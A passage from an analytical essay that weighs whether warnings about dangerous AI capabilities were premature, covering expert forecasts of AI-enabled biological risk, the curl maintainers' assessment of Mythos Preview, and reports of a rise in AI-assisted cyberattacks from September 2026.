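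The later survey also doesn't seem to reflect the experts' belief that AI reaching the virology score would raise the risk fivefold. Its 77 respondents gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028, even though o3 had already reached the milestone. They were different people answering a slightly different question, which also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage, so the comparison is rough. But their estimates were much lower than a fivefold increase would imply, so either they didn't know that o3 had reached the milestone, or they thought it less important than the first group had expected.

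The trial result changed the respondents' views only a little. Among the 65 people who answered a second time, the median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI models to finish if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. This forecast implies slow progress, and forecasts of test scores have underestimated progress before. If a new trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the respondents would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.7%.

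### The case that the alarms were premature

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview, without a cyber catastrophe. They can argue that if such a model were dangerous, one should have happened by now. In December 2025, when OpenAI was warning about its upcoming models, the threat analyst Allan Liska told SC Media that it was "important to not overhype", even as AI capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards increased.

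A few months without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a released model lacks dangerous capabilities. If releasing a model created a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through the first three months without one would still be about 97%. Five years without one would be stronger evidence, since the chance of that would be only 59%. Even then, safeguards might have prevented a catastrophe that the model was capable of enabling.

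The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in its code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. This fairly challenges claims that the model can find serious flaws anywhere. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and several AI tools had reportedly already scanned it, so there may have been little left to find. The result is also little evidence about the skill that improved most in Mythos Preview, which was exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

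The curl result may suggest that models crossed a threshold for finding flaws earlier than people noticed. If older tools had already caught nearly everything that Mythos Preview could find, the ability existed before April 2026. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that those models could have found the flaws themselves.

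Scepticism is better supported in biology. Judging by the laboratory trial, some indicative thresholds there were probably too low to indicate the danger they were meant to track, at least for the models of mid-2025.

### Attacks since September 2026

The first large effect of stronger cyber models was on defence. Epoch AI's count of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities from 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase is due to heavy spending on the search for vulnerabilities. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

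Attacks were slower to rise. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, Martin reported record numbers of software fixes but no comparable increase in attacks. Officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

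The November reports may have measured different things, since attackers can use AI without exploiting the newly discovered flaws. Or the rise may have begun weeks before the evidence was clear, because it takes time for victims to discover attacks and for investigators to establish that AI was involved. In that case, even the effects were detected late.

The NCSC's account falls between the sceptics' view and the most alarming predictions. Attackers were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. But the agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, that their activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of it. This looks much more like OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns bottlenecks to the scale of operations, than its Critical threshold, which concerns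 new kinds of attack. An evaluator who watched only for novel attacks would have missed the increase in activity.

Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. AISI found a lag of four to seven months, so comparable open models should have appeared between June and September, just before or as the attacks began to rise. This timing is consistent with better models causing the increase but doesn't prove it, because attackers had also started using new software for running AI agents. If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, open models with similar cyber ability could appear between January and April 2027.
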